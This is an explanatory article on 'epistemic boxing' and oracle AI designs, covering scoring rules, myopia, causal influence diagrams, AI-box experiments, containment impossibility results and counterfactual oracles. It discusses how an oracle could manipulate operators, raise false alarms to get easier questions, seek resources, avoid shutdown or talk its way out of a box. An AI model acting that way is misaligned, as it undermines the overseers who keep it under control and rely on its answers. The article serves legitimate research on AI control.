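# Epistemic boxing: confining an AI to answering questions under a model in which its answers change nothing

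## What it means to box an AI through its model of the world

Epistemic boxing is a proposed way of making a powerful artificial intelligence safe to consult. It restricts what the system models and what its score depends on, so that the system never scores better by influencing the world through its answers. The system only answers questions. Its designers treat the questions as draws from a fixed probability distribution, and the environment that supplies the correct answers as a random process that the system's answers do not affect. "Epistemic boxing" is not an established term; researchers write about AI boxing, oracles, passive environments and intervention incentives.

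One worry about AI is that a system much more capable than people could steer the future towards goals that its makers got wrong. One response is to restrict what the system can do. *Thinking inside the box* defines an Oracle AI as one that acts on the world only by answering questions, and "oracle" has been the usual word for such a system since.

An oracle normally sits in a physical box, such as a computer with no network connection in a locked room. EA Forum's *AI boxing* describes this as a "capability control method" in which engineers arrange the machine's surroundings so that it interacts with the outside as little as possible. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed machine affects the world through what it tells people, and a sufficiently skilled one might talk its keepers into letting it out. The *Boxed AI* entry on the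 reference site Arbital therefore covers not only building sandboxes and worrying about leaks, but also designing the system's preferences so that it has no incentive to leave the box or manipulate anyone, which is what epistemic boxing attempts to do.

Two human forecasters show the difference. One is paid to predict accurately whether it will rain tomorrow. She has a telephone and an open door, but no call she could make would change the weather, so she has no reason to make one. The other is paid to predict accurately which bank will fail next. He is much more tightly confined, in a cell with one slot for passing out notes, but his notes can start a run on a bank, which can make his forecast come true.

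### Questions, targets and scores

The formal model runs in rounds. Each round starts with a question q drawn from a fixed question distribution D, and the system gives an answer a. The environment then produces a target y, the fact or event used to score the answer, with probability P(y | q) (the probability of y given q). A formula S(a, y) turns the answer and target into a number. For example, D might pick a town and a date from a long list. The answer a might then be the system's reported probability of rain there that day, and y whether it rained.

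D and P together make up a stochastic environment model, which describes the environment as a random process and gives a probability for each question and each correct answer. It simplifies the more general model in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), in which an agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent produces an output and receives an input, which consists of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. A probability distribution μ gives the chance of every sequence of inputs, given the agent's outputs. The mathematics is the same whether the environment really is random or is deterministic and μ represents somebody's uncertainty about which environment it is.

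If μ is known, the best agent looks ahead. It averages over the inputs that might come, assumes that it will respond to each as well as possible, and picks the output with the highest expected total reward. Hutter gives the example of chess with a reward only for winning, where an agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly. Looking ahead also makes a capable agent worrying, because μ depends on the agent's outputs and the agent can therefore steer what happens. In the oracle's model, P(y | q) does not include the answer a. Hutter calls an environment "passive" if the agent's output does not influence it. The reward still depends on the output, since a wrong prediction scores worse than a right one, but the sequence to be predicted does not.

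In practice the system isn't given P. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the ways the world might be, and updates it to a posterior as data arrive. Say a town is either dry, with rain on 20% of days, or wet, with rain on 60%, and the prior gives each an even chance. The probability of rain on the first day is then 40%. If it does rain, the posterior for "wet" rises to 75%, and the forecast for the next day to 50%. Hutter builds on a prior due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which covers every computable process and gives more weight to those that short programs can generate. In pure prediction, if the true probabilities are computable, this prior's forecasts converge on them, and the expected squared error, summed over an endless sequence of bits, stays below a constant proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. However, no computer can calculate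 the prior exactly.

The choice of S also matters, because an oracle that isn't trying to influence the world will still overstate its confidence if the score rewards doing so. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. For a numerical quantity F, Armstrong and O'Rourke's version requires that the expected score be highest when the report o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², meets this requirement. For example, if rain counts as 1, no rain counts as 0, and the true chance of rain is 0.7, a report of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, compared with −0.25 for a report of 0.5 and −0.30 for a report of 1.

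Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a recipe for a whole family of such rules. Take any strictly convex, differentiable function g and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

This is the height at F of the tangent to the curve g at o. Since the tangent is a straight line, its expected height is its height at the expected value of F. A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so the expected height is greatest when the tangent touches the curve at the expected value of F, which happens when o equals that value.

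### Why the total score splits into separate questions

Now take a system that answers n questions and maximises the expected sum of its scores, with unlimited foresight and cunning. Three independence assumptions are needed:

- Answers do not affect later questions. Each q comes from D, whatever the earlier answers were.
- Answers do not affect their targets. Each y follows P(y | q), whatever the system answers now or answered before.
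- Answers do not affect how the formula scores them. S stays the same function and works from a true record of y.

The expected score of answer a to question q is V(q, a) = Σ_y P(y | q) · S(a, y). Because targets, scoring and questions are fixed, q comes up with probability D(q) in each round, and a scores V(q, a) on average when it does, regardless of what happened earlier. The expected total is therefore the sum of the expected values of V(q, a) over the n rounds, and each answer appears in exactly one term.

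No term can exceed what the best answer to its question would earn. A system that simply gives the best answer every time reaches this ceiling in all rounds at once, so the highest possible expected total is

n · (sum over q of D(q) · max over a of V(q, a)).

No long-range plan can do better than giving the answer that scores best. An answer that flattered the reader, moved a market or got the door unlocked would score no higher, because the formula doesn't include those effects. Under a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the probability the AI actually assigns.

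Hutter has the same result in a different setting. When an agent predicts a sequence from a known distribution, maximising all future reward is equivalent to maximising only the next reward. He also treats environments that break into independent episodes, where the overall probability is a product of one factor per episode. There the best output depends only on the current episode, though planning ahead within an episode may still matter a great deal, as in chess. So under the independence assumptions, myopia, meaning caring only about the score of the current question or episode, does not reduce the system's total reward.

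When P is unknown and the system has to learn it, the split holds only if the system learns the same thing whatever it answers. This is true in Hutter's prediction of a string of bits, since a right-or-wrong signal reveals the bit either way. It fails in another of his examples, where an agent looks for the minimum of an unknown function with two inputs and possible values 1 to 4. The agent tries one input and sees a 2. The average for the untried input is 2.5, so a greedy agent repeats its first choice forever and never finds out whether the other is a 1. An agent that looks ahead would sometimes accept a worse expected result to learn something. An oracle whose feedback depended on its answers would have the same reason to give an answer that it did not think best. Its choice of answer in one round would then depend on later rounds, though that isn't yet a reason to change the world.

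A small example shows what can happen without the assumption that answers don't affect later questions, which seems the most harmless of the assumptions. The system scores 1 for a correct yes or no and 0 for a wrong one. Question 1 asks whether a factory pump will pass its inspection, and the chance of a pass is 0.6. Question 2 normally comes from a pool in which half the questions are certain to be answered correctly and half are coin-flips, so the average score is 0.75. Suppose that a "no" to question 1 worries the operators. The inspection goes ahead as planned, but they cancel the evening run and next ask whether the pump will run this evening, which the system can answer correctly every time.

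| Case | Question 1 | Question 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| "No", and question 2 stays as it was | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| "No", and the operators stop the pump | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The false alarm now earns the higher total score, because it loses 0.20 on the first question and gains 0.25 on the second. To prefer it, the system needs only a score that covers both questions and a correct model of its operators. It doesn't have to be hostile or care about pumps.

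The obvious fix is to make the system myopic by design, so that only the first column counts when it answers question 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke require something similar of an oracle that may only choose from a short list of safe answers, because if its reward depended on many answers, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

Myopia does not help, however, when an answer can affect the outcome it predicts, as when a trusted forecast of bankruptcy scares off creditors. The choice of scoring rule, which was a matter of taste, then affects the system's incentives. With g(o) = o², the recipe above yields −(F − o)² + F². Armstrong and O'Rourke can treat this as equivalent to squared error because the oracle cannot influence the F² term. If it can, the two rules are no longer equivalent. A perfect forecast earns 0 under squared error whatever F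 turns out to be, so the system gains by making F predictable. Under the other rule a perfect forecast earns F², so the system gains by making F large.

In scoring, the danger is that an answer could sway the judge or corrupt the record. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers a strict standard that applies here. It defines a reward as uninfluenceable if the reward function evolves the same way under every policy the system could follow as it would if the system did nothing. A human grader who can be charmed by a well-written answer does not meet that standard.

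### No incentive does not mean no effect

A causal influence diagram makes it easier to see what has and hasn't been shown. It is a graph whose nodes represent the system's decision, its score and the relevant parts of the world, and whose arrows represent causes. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say that an agent has an intervention incentive on some part of the world if being able to control that part would raise its best achievable expected score. They prove that a graph allows an intervention incentive on a node exactly when a directed path still leads from that node to the score after the arrows for observations that are of no use to the decision are deleted.

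An ordinary question-answering system that makes forecasts fails this test. The state of the world determines whether its answer is correct, so there is an arrow from world to score. People read the answer and act on it, so there is also an arrow from answer to world. Everitt and colleagues treat the first as a matter of incentive and the second as a matter of ability. In their sense, someone can have an incentive to control something they cannot affect, and their example is wishing that gravity were weaker. A system can gain by influencing the world through its answers only if both arrows are present, so a designer can prevent this by removing either one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a design that removes the arrow from world to score. The system then has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world, although people may still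 read its answers and act on them.

The derivation above therefore shows only that the system has no incentive to influence the world, not that its answers are harmless. Suppose the question is which bank had the thinnest reserves on the last day of December. The target is recorded in a ledger, and no answer can alter it. Even if all the independence assumptions hold and the system gives the true answer because that scores best, publishing that answer could start a bank run. Similarly, a poisoner could use a true answer about which of ten compounds is deadliest, even though the target is an old laboratory measurement.

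Removing the incentive is still very valuable. In those cases the harm comes from a truth and from what people do with it, and the AI has not searched the possible answers for the one that would move people most. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible outputs would get it released. Such a system will find that output if it gains from being released. Otherwise, the output is one string among many, and usually a poor answer to the question.

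"Usually" is needed because the argument doesn't cover ties. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single reported probability has one best value. An answer in prose has thousands of phrasings, and many of them may earn the same score while affecting a reader quite differently. The score gives the system no reason to choose or avoid a manipulative phrasing among them.

An oracle with no effects would not be worth building. According to Arbital, the central difficulty of boxing is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to matter. Arbital's example is a machine that reports only whether given theorems have proofs in standard set theory. Such a machine might well be safe, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

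### A model without influence, or a world without it

The answer a may be missing from P(y | q) because it has no influence on y, as when the question is whether a number is prime or what a sealed ledger contains. Or the designers may have left it out even though people read the answers and act on them. The formula is the same and the derivation is valid in both cases, but in the second case the derivation is about the scores the model predicts, and the real scores can differ.

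Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about their diagrams. A graph with no path from the decision to some node implies that the agent cannot affect that node. But many graphs only approximate reality, and a capable agent may find a way to affect the node that the graph omits. They cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which a diagram of the game's intended design would not include.

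Whether a system could discover its own influence depends partly on its prior. Suppose it gives 1% probability to the hypothesis that its answers affect their targets, and then sees five results, each four times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. The posterior rises to about 91%. If the prior were exactly zero, the posterior would stay at zero whatever the results, because Bayes' rule only reweights hypotheses that already have some probability. Hutter's theory includes both kinds of system. His general agent considers every computable environment, including those that respond to its outputs. When he restricts the class to passive environments, the agent reduces to a pure predictor.

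This kind of box is literally epistemic, since the system cannot come to believe that its answers matter. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay about cases where several forecasts would each come true if announced, proposes roughly this. Its oracle ignores the consequences of its own prediction when choosing it, which the essay calls a type of "partial agency". From the oracle's point of view, the rest of the world is then constant and only one prediction is valid. Other designs try to remove the influence itself, at least on the score. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the physical set-up ensures that nothing the agent does during an episode can change the outside world in a way that affects the rewards it cares about. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance, and the paper accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that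 an outside world exists without ever observing it.

If an AI's answers do affect the world, leaving that influence out of its model causes two problems. First, its forecasts can be wrong, because they describe a world in which nobody heard them. Second, training can favor answers that influence the world. If the designers keep whichever versions of the system scored best in use, they are selecting on scores that depend partly on what the answers brought about. They would then tend to keep versions whose answers happened to make themselves true or lead to easier questions, even if none of those versions represented its own influence.

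## Sealed computers and the first question-answering designs, 1973 to 2017

Programmers worried about sealing in untrustworthy software long before anyone proposed boxing an AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program and has to give it private data, such as tax records for an accounting program. The program may harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing leaks the "confinement problem". A confined program can pass information only to the program that called it.

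Even with the obvious routes closed, a program can leave data in storage that another program later reads. It can use a channel that has to exist, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a "covert channel", one that nobody intended for passing information, such as the load the program puts on the computer. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A program would be confined if it had no memory and never called another program, but he thought this rule "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system break it. He preferred to let the customer decide in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. If enforcing that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels carry.

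Most of this carries over to a boxed AI, but the definition exempts output to the caller. That exemption is harmless in Lampson's setting, where the caller owns the data. With an oracle, the caller is the person who needs protection. The remaining danger is the other injury, a program that does not do what it should. Lampson set it aside because he saw no general solution short of certifying the program, and because a dissatisfied customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence. Having that evidence is less reassuring if the output was advice that somebody has already followed.

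### A simulated world with no news of ours

The philosopher David Chalmers took isolation much further. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, describes a plan to create AI inside simulated worlds, where accelerated evolution might produce intelligence far beyond ours while people watched from outside. Each world would be "leakproof", meaning that nothing its inhabitants did could let them out. Chalmers presented this as the safest and most plausible route to such intelligence.

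In 2010 he argued that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is no use to people unless it affects them. They must at least observe it, and by then information has already left the simulation and affected somebody. The observers can also choose to connect the system to the outside world, so the seal could fail even if the software were flawless.

For this reason the seal has to block information going in as well as out. The AI should receive no messages from people and no human texts, from which it could learn how people think. Its world should also have as few quirks as possible that might reveal a designer. Even then, a system far more intelligent than people might find clues they had missed, or act on the possibility that designers exist. Chalmers concluded that confining such a system would almost certainly fail. He still thought the method could give people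 time to study earlier and weaker systems, and that it was safer than building them with bodies in our world.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated the idea as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for confining an AI more securely, which he said might delay harm. He also held that nobody should ever let the AI out. Chalmers, replying to commentators in *The Singularity*, was not sure he agreed. He argued that someone will probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

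An oracle can't work in a world like this. A system with no information about our banks cannot forecast which of them will fail, and a system trained on human writing breaks the rule about inputs before anyone asks it a question. To get useful answers, people have to give up most of the seal on inputs and rely on restricting the system's outputs and shaping its goals.

### Precautions for an oracle

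LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for a question-answering AI. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sorts the precautions by what they restrict.

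Physical precautions are meant to stop the machine acting on its surroundings. It has no manipulators and sits in a shielded cage, perhaps in a concrete bunker with explosives around it. Armstrong favours "dumb" barriers because an AI might hack an electronic lock but could not break through a wall. These barriers don't stop the AI from manipulating the people who talk to it. As evidence, Armstrong cites five informal trials in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of them. An adversary of human ability can therefore sometimes succeed, though five trials are too few to establish a rate.

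Armstrong's "epistemic" precautions limit the information that flows in and out. Epistemic boxing, despite its name, has more in common with his motivational precautions, since it concerns what the system gains from its answers. He ranks restricting the output, for example to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", as the most useful epistemic precaution. This slows down any attempt at manipulation, though the limit weakens with use. One such answer can carry any of three messages, but ten in a row can carry any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A probability given to three decimal places can carry any of about a thousand in a single answer. Limiting the number of possible messages also doesn't control their content, so even a plain "yes" can push people in a certain direction.

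The next measure is to reset the oracle after each run, which again applies Lampson's rule about memory and is meant to prevent some kinds of long-term plan. However, people still remember what the oracle told them, and the pump operators in the earlier example would still react to a false alarm. So a reset alone does not ensure that answers have no effect on later questions.

Armstrong expected restricting the input to help least. A very capable system could deduce a great deal from any question, and nobody can calculate how much without knowing what a better reasoner would infer.

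Motivational precautions aim to give the oracle no reason to cause harm. Armstrong saw the most room for progress here, but the motivations that are easiest to instil are the hardest to check. Programmers could write explicit rules, but a rule such as "stay in the box" needs definitions of the AI (including its copies), the box and staying. Those definitions must allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser beam. Programmers could avoid writing definitions by training the system with rewards for good behaviour, but then they can't be sure which concepts it has learned, and it has a strong incentive to study the people who give the rewards. Or they could specify a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. Checking that an AI follows such a formula is easier than writing a safe one. Armstrong suggested one modest use for a utility function, to make an oracle indifferent to the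 effects of its answers on people. The counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when its answer is erased unread, develops that idea.

He also proposed checks to catch a misbehaving oracle. People could ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time. After the oracle had answered, they would pick a thousand answers at random and verify them thoroughly. If 0.3% of all answers were wrong, the chance of a thousand correct results would be only about 5%, so a clean test is good evidence of a low error rate. The test is poor protection against rare sabotage, because if one answer in a million were a trap, the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it. People could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, since a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one.

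Armstrong's main reason for building an oracle despite these weaknesses, instead of trying to build a safe AI that acts freely, is that an oracle's specification is much shorter. The designers don't have to write down anyone's full set of values. A libertarian and a communist would want very different things from an AI that ran the world, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. The argument is plausible, but people can agree on a short description without knowing how to build a system that meets it, and Armstrong called his review of the methods "a generally discouraging exercise".

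### Why "answer accurately" is a risky goal

Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* relates an argument that wanting accuracy may not be harmless. The argument is that an oracle could believe many things, few of them correct, so arriving at the correct ones takes an optimisation process with a goal. That alone doesn't show much, since a pocket calculator also picks one correct answer out of many wrong ones. The risk arises when a system can also choose actions that change the world, or answers that lead people to change it, and chooses them based on how accurate its answers will be.

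A standard formula for forecasting error shows what such a system could gain. Let F be the quantity to forecast and I everything the oracle has worked out by the time it answers. If it reports the expected value of F given I, then

expected squared error = Var(F) − Var(E[F | I]).

The first term is the variance of F, which measures how much the quantity fluctuates. The second measures how much of that fluctuation the forecasts track. The error therefore falls if the forecasts improve or the quantity becomes steadier.

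Suppose a city's daily demand for electricity has a variance of 9 and the forecasts account for 5 of it, leaving an expected error of 4. More sensors and computers might raise the 5 to 7 and cut the error to 2. An accuracy-seeking system therefore has a use for more resources, and it need not stop benefiting from them at a level people would think reasonable. Strict rationing might instead cut the variance of demand to 1, so the error would be at most 1 even if the oracle learned nothing new. A permanent blackout would reduce the error to zero. A system that seeks only accuracy would prefer the blackout, because its goal doesn't take into account what people use electricity for.

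If the goal covers many answers over time, the oracle also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot give correct answers once it is off. As in the pump example, it has a reason to steer people towards easy questions too.

The independence assumptions deal with most of this. If answers can't affect their targets, no answer can steady the demand for electricity, and if they can't affect later questions, no answer can make those easier. But the assumptions don't cover computing power. The earlier derivation assumed that the system always finds the best answer. A real system has limited computing power, so an answer that persuaded its operators to buy more computers would improve its later scores even if every question, target and scoring formula stayed the same. Myopia removes this incentive for an oracle that acts only through its answers, because computers that arrive after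 an answer can't improve it. The incentive returns if the system can do anything besides answering while it is still thinking.

### The dilemma of the useful channel

Even if engineers stopped every leak and only the answer left the box, they would still face Arbital's problem that an answer that matters can also influence its readers.

This follows from what makes information valuable. Suppose a town has a 5% chance of a flood each spring. Evacuating costs 10, and being caught by the flood costs 100. Without a forecast the town stays put, at an expected cost of 5, because evacuating every year would cost 10. With a perfectly reliable forecast it evacuates only when a flood is coming, at an expected cost of 0.5. The forecast is worth 4.5 a year, all of it because people leave when they would otherwise have stayed. If the answer never changed what they did, it would be worth nothing. But an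 oracle with that influence could also empty the town when no flood is coming. If the townspeople come to rely on it and stop watching the river, a false "no flood" becomes dangerous too.

The safest answers are those that readers don't have to take on trust. A simple program can check a formal proof line by line, no matter how clever the machine that wrote it. Proofs that critical software meets its specification would be worth having even if they fell far short of saving the world, the very demanding test that Arbital sets for such theorems. The checker confirms only that the theorem follows from the axioms, so people must still decide whether the theorem describes the system they care about.

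The dilemma is about the effects of an AI's answers and doesn't settle what the AI's incentives must be, so a designer who accepts that people will act on the answers can still try to make the AI's score independent of what those people do.

### What the halting problem rules out

Another hope was to test an AI in the box and release it only if it proved harmless. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (preprint 2016, published 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no such test could work in general.

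Their proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program G that reads the code of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the answer is yes, G runs forever, and if it is no, G stops. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about G.

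Alfonseca and colleagues turn a test for harm into a test for halting:

1. Assume that a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops on I, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
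4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. This would work for every T and I, which is impossible, so the procedure Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A locked room that lets nothing out prevents harm, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

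The proof is sound, but its core is not new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces it to a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice. The title of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what the theorem supports. CSER's main objection is that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers need to know about the particular program in front of them. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is plainly safe, and researchers have formally verified an entire operating system.

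Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but think it can't help with a superintelligence, which would use a fully general programming language and take in the state of the world. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

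Lampson's work suggests a further answer, which holds even if the AI does run arbitrary programs. He pointed out that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. For instance, engineers could put any program behind a filter with a timer. The filter passes on "yes" or "no" and prints "undetermined" if the program outputs anything else or runs out of time. If the filter and the hardware work, the reader sees only one of three words, and nobody has to predict what the program will do. One of those words could still lead someone to do harm, depending on what they asked and how they use the answer.

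Alfonseca and colleagues also say that any practical test must accept some positive error rate. But a test can be designed to err on the side of caution. If it approves only programs for which it has a valid proof of safety, it never approves a harmful one, as long as the proof covers the right kinds of harm, but it also fails to approve some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes this trade-off exact for a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether to let it run, under the rule that the program must never perform one forbidden operation. Watching programs run will eventually expose every violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program. One of his examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation only if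 it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that this obstacle is not typical of random code and comes from programs built to defeat the checker. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so if a capable AI writes the programs and benefits from getting them past the gatekeeper.

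He shows that a gatekeeper can have a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. An oracle's designers are in a better position still, because they can choose a program that is easy to reason about. CSER's reply depends on their doing so, and CSER concedes that the consequences of complex programs may remain very hard to predict in practice. A system that learned its behaviour from rewards is a hard case because, as Armstrong noted, having its code does not help people who can't understand it.

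## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer, 2012 to 2019

Designers can't easily stop people from acting on an oracle's answers, but they can choose which occasions count towards its score. Armstrong's way of doing this grew out of a different problem, how to measure an AI's effect on the world. Judging that an AI changed little requires comparing the actual world with one in which the AI did nothing, which nobody can observe. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong replaced that unobservable world with an event that could actually happen. A "master" AI takes a single action, writing the program for a second AI and sending it down a wire. A chance event X determines what arrives. Usually X = 1 and the program gets through unchanged, but occasionally X = 0 and the wire erases it. The master can therefore estimate what would happen if the second AI had never existed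 by assigning probabilities to what would follow if X = 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a similar device, with a signal that switches the AI on after crossing an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is a bounded reward for some task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Comparing whole worlds directly doesn't work, because one contains a running AI and the other doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each world by millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of readings.

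Critics doubted that such a penalty would stop an AI from interfering with the world. A commenter on the 2012 proposal imagined an oracle whose harmless "yes" makes the reader sneeze, which prevents a hurricane from destroying Florida. The oracle then breaks out and destroys Florida itself to undo the effect of its answer. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on what the AI expects. If it can't foresee which sneezes stop hurricanes, it gives the hurricane much the same probability either way and has no expected change to undo.

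A system that acts freely needs this kind of penalty because its designers want it to do something in the case where the signal gets through. An oracle only has to answer, so its designers can define its goal entirely in the case where the signal is cancelled, without measuring its impact.

### The counterfactual oracle

Suppose that the operators switch an oracle off as soon as it answers, and only then read what it wrote. As Armstrong and O'Rourke observe, this oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, but it gains nothing by being right either. Their counterfactual oracle adds rare occasions on which the answer goes to an automatic scorer instead of to people. Each episode runs as follows:

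1. People ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A chance event E, the "erasure", either happens or doesn't. Its probability is small and fixed.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a score of 0 and shuts down immediately. People then read o.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F from a source chosen in advance, awards the score S(F, o) and ends the episode.

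The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is P(E) multiplied by the expected value of S(F, o) given E. If the oracle can't influence the erasure, P(E) is a constant and doesn't affect which answer is best. After an erasure nobody reads o, so F follows the same distribution whatever o was. The best answer is then the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

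If the erasure probability is 1 in 100, an accurate forecast that would score 0.9 after an erasure has an expected reward of 0.009. A highly persuasive answer that would score 0.1 as a forecast has an expected reward of 0.001. Its effect on a reader can't increase that reward, because the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

The causal diagrams have one arrow from the answer to the world and another from the world to the score, but the two are never present on the same occasion. The answer can affect the world only when people read it, and the score depends on the world only when the answer has been erased.

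The oracle also mustn't be able to tell in advance whether people will read its answer. If it could tell that they would, every answer would earn 0 and it would have no incentive to give a true one. People get useful answers only because the oracle must answer before it is decided whether the answer will be erased.

One erasure can cover several questions, with the scores for F₁ to F_m added together inside the bracket that I_E multiplies. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. They use the earlier recipe for scoring rules, with a function g that both rises and curves upwards. An oracle that names an outcome of probability p and reports p honestly has an expected score of g(p). With g(p) = p², the expected score is 0.25 for an outcome with probability 0.5 and 0.09 for one with probability 0.3, so the oracle names the more likely one.

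The system doesn't need to pursue rewards. In response to a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a plain sequence predictor is enough. It predicts what it would observe next if an erasure had happened.

### One scored answer in a hundred

A small probability of erasure, P(E), is no drawback for an ideal oracle that already understands the world, but a system that learns from its scores gets them only when an erasure happens. If P(E) is 1 in 100, collecting a thousand scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Raising it to 1 in 10 reduces that to about 10,000, but people then lose about one answer in ten. Asking for twenty quantities in each episode also yields more scores, although forecasts about the same week's share prices partly repeat one another.

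Scoring also takes time and money. A three-month forecast can't be scored for three months. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. Someone therefore has to pay for a trial whenever the answer is erased unread.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restated the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that come with correct answers. In this design, the system keeps training during use on a random selection of live questions, and the oracle has no influence on the correct answers. Christiano had reached the same idea separately. His *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* starts from the usual practice of collecting data, training a system and then deploying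 it. Conditions may change after deployment, or the system may have learned accidental patterns in its training data. If any live question might be used for training, and the system can't tell which, then training questions can't differ from the others in any way it could notice.

That guarantee concerns where the questions come from, and it doesn't rule out rare mistakes. If one answer in a thousand were badly wrong, ten scored answers would have only a 1% chance of including a bad one. Dai also warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while adjusting to new conditions.

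The learner should skip episodes in which someone reads the answer, rather than treat their scores of 0 as feedback. Under squared error, for instance, 0 is the highest possible score, so a learner that counted those zeros would update as if nearly all its answers had been perfect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small simulation in which a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased unread, company number i earned 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If the public saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the network forecast 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, publishing the forecast raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased. Its squared error fell to zero on those episodes but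 not on published forecasts.

The second error should settle at about 19. A network that perfectly predicts the profits companies would earn if nobody read the forecasts publishes v for a company that then earns 1.3v, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies. For the company that would have earned 6, the accurate published forecast is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. This is a fixed point, a prediction that is accurate once its own effect is taken into account, and the counterfactual oracle isn't trained to find it. The simulation confirms that such an oracle learns to forecast the unread profits. It doesn't test resistance to manipulation, since a small network that outputs one number doesn't plan to manipulate anyone.

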